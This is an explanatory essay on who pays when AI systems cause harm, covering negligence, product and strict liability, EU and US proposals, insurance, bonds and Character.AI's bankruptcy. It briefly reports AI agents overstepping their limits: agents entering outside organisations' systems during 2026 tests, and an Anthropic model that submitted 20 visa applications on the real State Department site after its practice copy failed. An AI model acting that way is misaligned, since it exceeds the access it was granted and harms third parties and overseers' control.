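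*Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars* (Kitson, 2026) reported that by October OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day investigating its agents' activity. At $500,000 a day, the company would spend $30 million, the price of the repair in the earlier example, in 60 days. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity* (2026) reported that the company was searching about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data and had alerted more than 100 organisations. Those organisations needed to know about a breach before they could secure their systems, though an investigation doesn't repair anything by itself.

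It is hard to say how much of this spending was due to reputation, because OpenAI also had reason to fear lawsuits and new regulation, and it had to understand the failures in order to keep selling agents. Developers rarely publish enough about their safety work for anyone to compare spending before and after a scandal. The victims also included a national government, which could get the attention of the company and the world, whereas Asato, even as a member of Parliament, says she needed a lawyer before X would act.

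## Can liability make AI companies pay for harm?

A company has more reason to care about harm to strangers if they can sue it. What they must prove in court largely determines whether they win and whether the company changes its behaviour.

### One injury under three standards

Suppose a pharmacy chain offers a chatbot built on another company's AI model. A customer who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether she can use ibuprofen for back pain, and the chatbot tells her it is safe. Taking both drugs raises the risk of internal bleeding, and she ends up in hospital with losses of $300,000.

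To win a negligence claim, she must prove that a company owed her a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused her injury. Many American judges use a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947: a company is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it would probably prevent. If a program that checks the chatbot's answers against a list of drug interactions costs $1 million a year and would prevent ten injuries like hers, worth $3 million in total, the company was careless to leave it out. But the facts she needs, such as what the company tested and which fixes it rejected, are in the company's own files.

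Product liability depends on the product instead of the company's conduct. The injured person must prove that the chatbot is a product and that a defect in it caused the injury. The defect can be a manufacturing fault, an unsafe design or a missing warning. For an unsafe design, American courts often ask for a reasonable alternative, and a chatbot with the drug check would be one. When a court compares the cost and safety of the two designs, its test can again be close to the one for negligence.

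Lawyers often call product liability strict, but a claimant still has to prove a defect. Under full strict liability, a claimant doesn't have to prove a defect or carelessness. Courts apply it to activities that stay dangerous however careful people are, such as blasting with explosives. *Strict liability is gaining traction* (Kahn, 2026) gives the example of keeping a tiger.

| Standard | What the customer must prove | How the company could still win |
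|---|---|---|
| Negligence | A company skipped a reasonable precaution, which caused her bleeding | It took reasonable care |
| Product liability | The chatbot is a product with a defect, which caused her bleeding | No safer design was practical, or the chatbot's advice is not a product |
| Strict liability | The chatbot's answer caused her bleeding | Something else caused it |

### Care, use and compensation

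In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), the economist Steven Shavell showed that the two rules can produce the same level of care but different amounts of a risky activity. For simplicity, suppose the pharmacy and the developer are one company. Its chatbot injures 15 customers a year without the drug check and five with it. The chatbot earns $1 million a year after the cost of the check.

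Under either rule, the company will buy the check, because it costs $1 million and prevents ten injuries for which the company would otherwise owe $3 million. Under negligence, a careful company owes nothing for the five injuries that remain, so the customers bear losses of $1.5 million and the chatbot keeps running. Under strict liability, the company pays the $1.5 million, loses $500,000 a year overall, and closes the chatbot or limits it to simpler questions.

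Closing the chatbot could leave people worse off overall. If it also saves customers time worth $2 million a year, and they pay nothing for it, its total benefit is $3 million against $1.5 million of harm. Under strict liability, the company pays for all the harm but gets no credit for benefits to other people. Under product liability, the five customers get money only if a practical design would have protected them.

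These companies expect to pay every valid claim. The company in the earlier example expected to bear only 10 percent of the harm it caused, partly because 40 percent of traced claims succeeded. If strict liability made all traced claims succeed, its share would rise to 25 percent, still below the 37.5 percent at which it would pay for the repair. The chance of tracing the harm would also have to rise from 50 to 75 percent for the company's share to reach that level.

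### Is a chatbot a product?

American courts have long hesitated to treat information as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court ruled against two people who needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom guide. The judges held that the ideas in a book were not a product, but they distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which pilots use more like a compass. The pharmacy's lawyers would compare its chatbot to the mushroom guide, and the customer's lawyers to a chart.

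Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots, after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed product liability claims about the app's design, but not about the ideas its chatbots expressed. She also let Garcia pursue claims against Google as the alleged supplier of a component. The ruling only allowed the case to continue. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective.

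Another ruling that month showed how hard negligence can be to prove. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a radio host, Mark Walters, had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because Walters had not shown that the company failed to take reasonable care. OpenAI had worked to reduce such errors and warned users about them. The journalist hadn't believed the story, so we can't infer from this case how a court would treat someone who lost a job over a similar error.

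### Europe's new directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive establishes that software, including AI systems, is a product, whether people download it or use it online. The directive applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. Rules based on the 1985 directive still govern older products, but a developer that substantially modifies an existing AI system may bring it under the new rules.

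A customer in Europe would have to show that the pharmacy's chatbot lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. If her claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes a defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she may need to show only that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The company then has to rebut the presumption. It can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence could matter a great deal for models whose behaviour surprises even their developers, although member states may remove it.

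The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data not used for work. It does not cover privacy violations, discrimination or purely financial loss on their own. A person in Asato's position could therefore claim for a diagnosed psychological injury but not for the images themselves, and an illustrator could not claim for lost commissions. Only individuals can claim, so a business whose systems were damaged by a rogue agent would have to claim under another law.

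A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have filled part of this gap. Claimants would still have had to prove fault, but courts could have presumed, under certain conditions, that the fault had caused an AI system's output. That might have helped an applicant whom a hiring tool had wrongly rejected. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". In May, members of one parliamentary committee rejected the text by 32 votes to 15 (Agence Europe, *MEPs deem directive on AI liability "premature" and "superfluous"*). The Commission then formally withdrew it (Kroet, 2025, *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals*). Supporters blamed pressure from the technology industry, while a Commission official blamed difficulties with the proposal (Bird & Bird, *Proposed EU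 AI liability rules withdrawn*).

Calls to revive it grew louder after AI agents got into outside organisations' systems during tests in 2026. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, says members of the European Parliament have argued that current law leaves people and businesses exposed to such experiments. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, has replied that the AI Act is enough. But the Act mainly regulates how companies develop and sell AI, so anyone seeking compensation still has to rely on liability law.

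### American bills and the White House's change of direction

Congress has several AI liability proposals but has passed no general law. The most developed proposal is the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act*, which Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. It would let individuals, state attorneys general and the federal government bring product liability claims over AI systems. The pharmacy customer could point to a safer design or argue that the existing one was "manifestly unreasonable". She could also ask a court to infer a defect if defects ordinarily cause her kind of injury, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that the bill would set back American AI and the economy.

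A March 2026 draft by Republican senator Marsha Blackburn would also allow negligence and strict liability claims but would override state rules on AI, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*. In August, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed only one of its selected bills, the Take It Down Act, as enacted.

The Trump administration preferred to rely on existing law. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that the best guarantee of safety was that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". He urged Congress not to exempt AI developers from liability, as Bracken (2026) reports in *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. OpenAI had supported an Illinois bill to limit liability. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for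 something narrower, a waiver for certain conversations about safety while companies worked on common standards.

On 9 October the administration's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to disclose incidents and "remedy any and all harm", but did not say what would happen if they refused. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reported that legal experts doubted current law was strong enough. The main American hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an AI agent acts on its own. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a human did it, and that "no one could be liable" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

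Two proposals address that gap. A bill from Hawley and Democrat Chris Murphy, which Stanciuc also describes, would make developers liable for not taking reasonable steps to restrict how well their models can hack, which is close to a negligence rule. A draft by Representative Lori Trahan would make developers responsible even if they took reasonable care. The administration meanwhile softened its approach. Eastland (2026) reports in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* that task force officials at a White House meeting on 12 November urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for at least 12 months so that companies would report more incidents.

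### A model bill for catastrophes

The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for American states that the Future of Life Institute published in July 2026, would go furthest towards strict liability. It treats developing and releasing the most powerful models as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting. Developers would be liable if their models caused at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or illnesses, more than $1 billion of property damage, or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. For deaths, injuries and property damage, claimants could add up losses over 12 months.

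The bill covers developers that have carried out a training run of more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, a threshold meant to cover only the largest companies. If several such developers contributed to the harmful model, a victim could collect full damages from any one of them, and that company could then recover the other developers' shares from them. Unaffiliated deployers and users would owe nothing under the bill, though other laws could still apply to them. Developers could not use contracts to make deployers pay on their behalf.

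None of this would help one pharmacy customer. If the same developer's models seriously injured 499 people in a year, the bill would give them nothing. With a 500th injury, the developer would owe $150 million, at $300,000 per person. The threshold also brings back the problem of proof, since claimants would have to show that hundreds of other people had suffered too. Victims of the Grok images would not qualify either, unless they could prove illness on that scale.

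The bill would not cover a small company that removed the safeguards from a large developer's model and released the result, if that company had never carried out a training run above the threshold. The original developer might have to pay instead. Holding the developer liable is defensible if it could have foreseen the alteration, but this does little to deter the company that removed the safeguards.

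### When liability works better than a ban

Bessent's preference has some support in economics. Gans uses his model of two competing technologies, A and B, to compare ways of controlling harm. Suppose people have learned that A is harmful but don't yet know whether B is. A regulator can ban A, tax it by the amount of harm it does, or make companies pay afterwards for any harm from either technology. Gans shows that the tax is always at least as good as the ban, and liability is always at least as good as the tax.

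The ban is worst because it removes A even from industries where A's benefits exceed its harm. The tax lets those industries keep A. But Gans assumes that a government can tax only a technology it knows to be harmful, so B goes untaxed and too many companies choose it. Liability makes companies account for the chance that B will turn out to be harmful too.

The size of the advantage matters as much as the order. In this example, A produces 2 units of benefit and causes 1.5 units of harm in the industry that suits it best. Both fall by the same proportion in other industries. B has a 25 percent chance of causing the same harm. The table shows the benefit left after harm, as a percentage of the best possible result.

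| Rule | B is as productive as A | B is half as productive as A |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 91% | 93% |
| Ban on A | 93% | 74% |
| Tax on A | 99.8% | 98.4% |
| Liability for harm from A or B | 100% | 99.7% |
| Liability, but companies bear only 10% of the harm | 92% | 94% |

Liability beats the tax by at most about one percentage point. Most of the improvement over a ban comes from charging companies for harm at all, and it hardly matters whether they pay before or after the harm occurs. The last row, which is not part of Gans's analysis, uses the 10 percent share from the earlier example. Liability then does worse than the tax in both columns, and slightly worse than the ban in the first. So the result depends on courts finding nearly all the harm and charging nearly all of it to the right companies. Gans calls liability after the fact "a relatively optimistic practical assumption".

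He also assumes that harm is less than the value an improved technology can produce. If it is greater, the case for a ban is stronger. Companies in the model can't pay more than the technology produces, so liability is a weak deterrent against disasters. If B produces 2 units and has a 25 percent chance of causing harm of 20, the expected harm is 5 but the company's expected bill is only 0.5, so it goes ahead. The model also assumes that everyone can switch technologies freely once harm appears. Where switching is hard, as it was for many GPT-4o customers, a payment made afterwards comes too late to keep that option open.

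### Proving who did what

The Future of Life Institute argues that proving negligence or a defect is an impossible burden when developers keep their design and safety decisions secret. Strict liability removes that requirement, but claimants still have to prove causation, which can defeat every claim when a harm has several possible causes. Suppose chatbot advice raises the number of people with a certain injury from 100 a year to 150. Each of the 150 has a one-in-three chance of having been hurt by the chatbot. A court that requires causation to be more likely than not will reject all their claims, even though the company injured 50 people. If the number had risen to 250, each would have a 60 percent chance, and the company might have to pay all 250 for harm it did to 150.

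Courts could instead award each person a share of the loss, such as one-third, so that the company's total bill matches the harm it did. Courts would need good statistics on how many injuries would have happened anyway, which nobody has for most AI harms. This approach would not help the graduates whom employers never hired, because nobody knows who they are.

Incident reports can make causes easier to trace. Hoefer (2026) argues in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that AI harms are easier to deal with when everyone works from the same factual record. He describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to practise on a copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real State Department site and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. According to Kahn, Anthropic seems to have discovered this only months later, while searching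 its logs. Without those logs, the government might never have known which company to ask about the applications.

Even with a clear record, the developer and deployer can blame each other. If the pharmacy's chatbot gives bad medical advice, the fault could lie in the developer's training, the pharmacy's instructions to the model, or both. Responsibility was easy to assign in a 2024 Canadian case because Air Canada ran the website where its chatbot misinformed a passenger about a bereavement fare. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but a tribunal rejected the idea and ordered the airline to pay the passenger about C$650 in damages.

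Under joint liability, the injured person can collect from one company and leave the companies to settle their shares later. The AI LEAD Act instead lets a deployer ask a court to dismiss it from the case if the developer is available and solvent, according to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). This makes the deployer a backup source of compensation, although it can still owe damages for misusing or substantially changing the system.

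Tsoy's model suggests that the exact split of liability between developer and deployer may matter less than lawyers think, because a developer with more liability charges higher fees. The Future of Life Institute's proposed ban on shifting liability by contract would not stop developers from raising fees. But it would replace a small deployer's risk of a ruinous bill with a predictable fee for every deployer, and a large developer can usually absorb the risk better. The split matters more when a company can't predict its liability or can't pay it.

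### Open models and new products

Strict liability could make companies stop publishing open-weight models, because a publisher loses control of its model on release and may earn nothing from other people's use of it. Under the Future of Life Institute's bill, the publisher would still be liable for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe within five years of release, including one caused by someone else's altered version.

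Supporters can reply that this is how strict liability should work. If nobody can control a model after release and it could help to kill hundreds of people, the company should take that risk into account before publishing it. But the company would not receive most of the benefits to people who use the model for free, so it might also hold back models whose benefits exceed their risks. The bill's high thresholds limit this problem. The EU directive limits it by exempting free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, though a company that builds such software into a commercial product is still responsible for that product.

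The five-year limit gives publishers some certainty, but it is harder to justify because copies of a model don't disappear after five years. Liability also has little effect on a foreign publisher with no American assets. The AI LEAD Act is meant to address this by requiring foreign AI providers to register an agent in the United States. That gives claimants someone to serve with a lawsuit but doesn't guarantee there will be any money to collect.

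*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, 2022) gives evidence from medicine that liability over one company's product can discourage useful products made by others. In the late 1980s, jaw implants made by a small company called Vitek began to fail. Vitek went bankrupt, so patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of material for each implant. DuPont won nearly all the cases, but they took years and cost millions. DuPont and other suppliers then placed restrictions on selling to makers of permanent implants.

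Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices. After the lawsuits, implant patenting fell by about 35 percent relative to the other devices. Patenting of the materials did not fall significantly. The suppliers' liability thus reduced patenting by their customers, the implant makers. Congress passed a law in 1998 to protect the suppliers.

AI developers are in a similar position because deployers build products on their models. But developers have a stronger reason to stay in the market than DuPont did, because they depend on selling access to their models, while implants were a tiny business that DuPont could leave with little loss. Developers might still drop risky fields such as medicine. Kahn raises another possibility, that developers will move into their customers' businesses. For example, a developer that has to pay for a pharmacy's mistakes may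 prefer to run the medical chatbot itself.

The number of patents is also a poor guide to whether patients were better off. Some of the implants that were never developed might have saved lives, and others might have failed. An earlier study by the same two economists found less patenting of medical devices in American states that limited doctors' malpractice liability, perhaps because doctors there had less reason to buy safer equipment. Liability can therefore encourage safety inventions as well as discourage risky ones. The implant case mainly shows the danger of suing suppliers who had little control over the product.

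### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a company from some liability if it does something that lawmakers want, such as passing an audit or publishing safety information. The RISE Act, which Republican senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would have protected AI developers from certain lawsuits when professionals such as doctors used their products. In return, developers would have had to publish details of how their models worked and where they failed. The protection would not have covered recklessness.

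Such a trade can encourage safety work even when victims could never prove that a company had neglected it. But it can also leave victims worse off. Suppose a company causes $10 million of harm a year and expects to pay 40 percent of it in damages, so victims bear $6 million. If an audit cuts the harm to $8 million but exempts the company from damages, victims bear the full $8 million. They gain only if the audit reduces harm by more than 40 percent, the share they would otherwise have recovered.

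If victims would have recovered only 10 percent of their losses, an audit that cut harm by 15 percent would help them. Safe harbours therefore make most sense where lawsuits rarely succeed, provided the audit is real. They work badly for someone like the pharmacy customer, who can identify the chatbot and keep a record of its answer. A company that already has immunity also has less reason to look for dangers its auditor missed.

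The White House's November proposal is milder because officials asked agencies to limit regulatory liability but did not propose to stop injured people from suing. American aviation has long used a similar exchange. A pilot who promptly reports an accidental violation to a NASA-run system can usually avoid a penalty, and other pilots learn from the report. How much AI reports helped victims would depend on whether victims could see them. If agencies kept the reports confidential, companies might tell officials about harm that the people affected still couldn't trace.

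The October order to disclose incidents and the November offer to reduce penalties can work together. A company that finds an incident in its logs may stay silent if disclosing it guarantees a fine and staying silent carries only a small risk of one. Lower penalties for prompt reports and high penalties for concealment would make disclosure the better choice. Neither measure would pay for any damage the reports uncovered.

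### How much of the money repairs anything?

Courts are slow even when a claimant succeeds. Garcia's son died in February 2024, she sued that October, and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026. A fake image, by contrast, can spread worldwide in an afternoon. Judges can order a company to remove material before a trial, and European courts will be able to presume facts that once took years to establish, but people still need a lawyer and enough money to wait.

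When many people each suffer a small loss, most won't sue alone. In the United States they can join a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone. If a company made fake images of 100,000 people and agreed to pay $50 million, that would be $500 each. If lawyers took a quarter, $37.5 million would be left. FTC staff found in *Consumers and Class Actions* (2019) that in the median case they studied, only 9 percent of the people who could file a claim did so. At that rate, 9,000 people would receive $500 each, a total of $4.5 million, and the court would have to decide whether the remaining $33 million should increase their payments, go to a charity or return to the company.

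Suppose the claimants spend a fifth of their money on getting images removed. That comes to $900,000, less than 2 percent of the settlement, and none of it helps the 91,000 people who never filed a claim. The company may still have borne the full $50 million cost, so the case could deter it from doing the same thing again even though it would repair almost none of the harm.

A settlement can repair more harm if it requires specific work. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion for using pirated books, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works. The settlement also required the company to destroy the pirated files, but not to retrain the models it had built. In the image case, the parties could set aside $10 million for a removal service open to all 100,000 people, whether or not they had filed a claim. Abatement settlements in other industries have used money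 this way.

When a court orders a company to delete images or secure a system, everything the company spends to comply goes toward repair. Asato's claim against xAI would have this effect if she won. Such an order works only while the company still exists to carry it out. According to Kahn, Character.AI had filed for bankruptcy by mid-October 2026.

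## What happens when the responsible company cannot pay?

When a court orders a company to pay more than it owns, the victims go without some or all of their compensation. Lawyers and economists call such a company judgment-proof. The company also has too little reason to prevent the harm, because it can't lose more than it owns. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

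### A $20 million company and a $500 million harm

Suppose a start-up with $20 million sells an AI system that has a 2 percent chance of causing $500 million of harm. A $3 million precaution would cut the chance to 1 percent and the expected harm from $10 million to $5 million, saving society more than it costs. But the start-up can lose only its $20 million, so the precaution would cut its own expected loss only from $0.4 million to $0.2 million. The start-up therefore doesn't spend the $3 million.

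Stricter liability wouldn't help, because this start-up already expects to lose every case. Cutting the risk by one percentage point would be worth $3 million to the start-up only if it had at least $300 million of its own money at stake.

Insurance can restore the incentive if the premium reflects the risk. An insurer that covers the whole harm and breaks even would charge $10 million without the precaution and $5 million with it, so the start-up would spend $3 million on the precaution to save $5 million in premiums. If the insurer charges every company the same premium, the precaution saves the start-up nothing. The table compares four arrangements, leaving out the effect of premiums on the company's own funds.

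| Arrangement | What the precaution saves the company | Does it spend the $3 million? | Money for victims after a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $0.2 million | No | $20 million |
| Full insurance, flat premium | Nothing | No | $500 million |
| $100 million of insurance, premium tracks risk | $1.2 million | No | $120 million |
| Full insurance, premium tracks risk | $5 million | Yes | $500 million |

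Insurance with a flat premium compensates the victims but doesn't make the harm less likely. The third arrangement fails because the policy is too small. It would have to cover $280 million, on top of the company's own $20 million, before the precaution paid for itself.

The start-up won't buy full insurance voluntarily. The cheapest way to get it is to take the precaution and pay the lower premium, which together cost $8 million and protect the company from an expected loss of only $0.4 million. If the system would earn $6 million, the start-up will sell it uninsured, but will drop it if the law requires full insurance.

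### Character.AI runs out of money

Megan Garcia told senators that her lawsuit over her son's suicide was the first wrongful death case of its kind against an AI company in the United States (*Testimony of Megan Garcia*, 2025). Other families then sued Character.AI, alleging that its chatbots had given their children sexual content or encouraged suicide, self-harm or violence. Settlements in early 2026 covered five cases, including Garcia's, according to a CNN report published in Egypt Independent (*Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the companies did not disclose the terms and that the court filings contain no admission of liability.

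On 12 October 2026 Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware under Chapter 11, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells itself. It listed assets of $50 million to $100 million, three years after investors had valued it at $1 billion. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company said it would wind the platform down if it could not find a suitable buyer.

In *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026), 404 Media reported, in the reporter's paraphrase, that the company blamed its bankruptcy partly on legal costs but also said its business was unsustainable even without them. The figures support this. From January to August 2026, the company spent $56.1 million on computing, or about $7 million a month, while its best month ever had brought in only $5.3 million. By August it was losing $8 million to $9 million a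 month, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which collects figures from the chief executive's declaration.

It would therefore be wrong to conclude that lawsuits destroyed a healthy company. After families sued, Character.AI added links to mental health resources and ended open-ended chats for users it identified as under 18, so liability had some effect while the company still had money. But a company that needs new investment to survive the year has little left to lose from the next lawsuit.

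### Where injured people stand among the creditors

Bankruptcy pauses most lawsuits against a company and makes the people suing it creditors. In May 2026, a New York judge paused a case in which two actors accused Lovo, an AI voice company, of training its system on their voices without proper permission. Lovo's bankruptcy petition estimated its assets at $245,224 and its liabilities at $17,788, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors' Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm's Bankruptcy* (2026). The liabilities estimate is too low to include much for the actors' claims.

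In an American bankruptcy, creditors are paid in a set order. Secured lenders have first claim on the property pledged to them. The costs of the bankruptcy come next, including lawyers' fees and bills since the filing, followed by certain wages and taxes. Unsecured creditors share what remains in proportion to what each is owed, and shareholders come last. People with injury claims usually rank as unsecured creditors, alongside unpaid suppliers. Unlike Garcia's son, a supplier could have protected itself by demanding payment in advance from a struggling company.

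Families who received their settlement money before the bankruptcy filing can usually keep it. Anyone Character.AI still owes has to claim the money in the bankruptcy, unless an insurer or another defendant pays.

The auction in early December raised more than the first offers suggested. Disney won a licence to some of the company's technology for $20 million, the price it had offered in October. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) describes the licence as perpetual but non-exclusive, so the company could also sell the technology to somebody else. A new company, Smirks and Pangs, won the app, brand and AI models with a bid worth more than $32 million. Only $24.7 million of that is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

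The two bids bring in $44.7 million in cash. If the company kept losing money at its August rate, it would lose between $21 million and $24 million from the filing to 31 December, when the sales are due to close. Suppose $20 million were then left for unsecured creditors with claims of $200 million, of which $50 million was for injuries. Each creditor would get 10 cents on the dollar, and the injured people would share $5 million.

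When a bankrupt company can't fully compensate the people it harmed, they may also be unable to claim the rest from whoever buys its assets. *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) states that Character.AI wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims to the fullest extent the law allows. Selling this way raises the price, because few bidders would want to take on lawsuits of unknown size. But the app can then continue under an owner who isn't liable for the harm it caused before the sale. Someone who realises years later that a chatbot harmed them may have no company left to sue. Asbestos manufacturers' bankruptcies addressed this problem by setting up trusts to pay future claimants.

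### What the states want from the buyer

State attorneys general have asked mainly for safeguards. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), a large group of them told the court on 14 October that any buyer should have to meet conditions that include checking users' ages by more than the birthdate they enter, removing characters that pose as doctors or therapists, and letting users delete their data before a sale. The states pointed out that the company's limits on chats with minors were voluntary, so a buyer could remove them.

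The standard contract that Character.AI offered bidders in November contained none of the 40 attorneys general's conditions on user data (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*). The judge had already indicated that he would overrule objections to the bidding rules. Later that month, 42 attorneys general opposed the sale itself because the buyer could ignore the company's privacy policy, refuse requests to delete data and pass the data on to a new owner (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Character.AI Chat Sale*). The data include private conversations from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Smirks and Pangs, the opening bidder, had been set up one day before Character.AI chose it (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*).

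Character.AI replied in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the buyer would run the platform but would not receive the accounts of users under 18. Excluding those accounts may not protect every child, because the states believe the company recorded many minors as adults between 2022 and 2025. The court has scheduled a hearing on the sales for 7 and 8 December.

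Requiring safeguards as a condition of a sale can protect future users but reduce what past victims receive. If a buyer would pay $25 million for the app without safeguards and $18 million with them, the condition leaves $7 million less for creditors, including people who have already been injured. The safeguards may be worth far more than that to the children who use the app next. A government could avoid this conflict by requiring the same safeguards of every companion chatbot before any of the companies failed, so that bidders would already have allowed for them in their prices.

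### Requiring insurance

Governments can also act before a company fails by requiring it to carry insurance. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues for this by comparing AI developers to drivers. Nearly every American state requires car owners to insure against injuring others. Because insurers pay the claims, they want accurate information about risk, and they fund an institute that tests how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians. The article contrasts insurers with private bodies that developers hire to verify their safety, which lose no money when they are wrong.

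The comparison works best for common accidents. Car insurers see millions of claims and can tell within a year or two whether a new braking system reduces injuries. Insurers would learn very little about rare disasters from claims. Suppose an insurer covered five AI developers for ten years. If each had a 1 percent annual chance of a disaster, there would be a 61 percent chance of no disaster in that time. If the annual chance were 2 percent, there would still be a 36 percent chance of none. Ten years without a disaster would barely help the insurer decide whether the start-up's precaution justified a $5 million discount. The insurer would have to inspect the AI systems and judge the risk directly.

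Many of an insurer's customers can also suffer the same failure at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 pharmacies, each with a 1 percent chance per year of a $1 million loss from its chatbot. The insurer expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, a reserve of $20 million will almost always be enough. If all the pharmacies use one AI model with a hidden fault, the insurer may instead face a 1 percent chance of paying $1 billion. The expected cost is the same, but the insurer needs access to 50 times as much money.

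Insurers also have to predict how courts will treat AI and how quickly developers will change their models. A price based on last year's model may be out of date before the policy ends. Some insurers have responded by refusing to cover the risk. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026), Cristian Trout writes that major insurers have begun to exclude AI from some policies as losses grow, while specialist insurers and start-ups try to fill the gaps. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley had drafted a broader exclusion for several kinds of policy, including those that cover company directors.

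Buyers have some alternatives. Since 2018, Munich Re has sold cover for AI systems that perform worse than promised. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering a policy, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, that pays for lawsuits over chatbot errors if the system has become less accurate since the policy began. These policies are better suited to a deployer whose chatbot gives wrong answers than to a developer whose model could cause a disaster. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower. Even $300 million is only a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay authors.

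A compulsory insurance law would have to deal with this shortage. If it required more cover than anyone sold, it would work as a ban. If it set a low minimum, as many states do for cars, it would help people with ordinary injuries but leave a developer with little reason to prevent a $500 million harm. Policies also commonly exclude harm the policyholder intended, so an insurer might refuse to pay for images that a company had deliberately allowed its users to make.

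Insurance can fund repair as well as compensation if the policy covers it. Cyber insurance often pays for investigators and data recovery soon after a breach, without waiting for a court to decide who was at fault. A policy for an image generator could pay for a removal service in the same way.

### Money posted before release

A government can require a company to post a bond before it releases a product. If the product causes harm, the money pays for repair, and if it doesn't, the company gets the money back. American coal companies have had to post bonds since 1977 to cover the cost of restoring the land they mine.

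A bond has two advantages over a lawsuit. The money is available even if the company fails, and an official can spend it on repair quickly if the rules clearly state when to do so. For example, a bond from xAI could have started paying for image removal in January 2026, without waiting for Asato's case to reach court.

The cost of tying up money makes bonds unsuitable for rare disasters. The start-up would need to post a $300 million bond before its $3 million precaution paid for itself. If investors want a 10 percent return and the posted money earns 4 percent, the bond costs $18 million a year, more than the $10 million of harm it is meant to address. A surety company could guarantee the bond for a fee, but it would have to judge the start-up's risk, as an insurer would.

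Bonds work better for harms that are likely and fairly cheap to repair. But they can fail if regulators relax the rules, as some states did when they let large coal companies rely on their own financial strength instead of setting money aside. Three of the biggest, Alpha, Arch and Peabody, filed for bankruptcy in 2015 and 2016. With AI, a regulator would also have to decide when to return the money. That is harder than in mining, where a company can show that it has restored the land, because the publisher of an open-weight model can't show that nobody will misuse a copy next year.

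### Parents, founders and investors

The people who profited from a company may still have money after the company runs out, but shareholders normally risk only what they invested. Courts can hold an owner responsible for a company's debts, but seldom do so without evidence that the owner abused the company's separate legal status.

Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, Google, and Google's parent, Alphabet. The judge let the claims against the founders continue but dismissed those against Alphabet, according to the plaintiffs' law firm Wisner Baum. Google did not own Character.AI, but in August 2024 it had rehired the founders and licensed the company's technology in a deal that The Wall Street Journal put at $2.7 billion. Much of that money reportedly went to Character.AI's shareholders.

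Garcia's son died six months before that deal, and she sued two months after it. Such a deal can weaken the position of injured people even if nobody acted improperly, because a company's value can be paid out to its investors long before the courts decide what it owes. Bankruptcy law allows some earlier payments to be recovered, but generally only if the company was trying to avoid its creditors, or got too little in return while it was insolvent or close to it.

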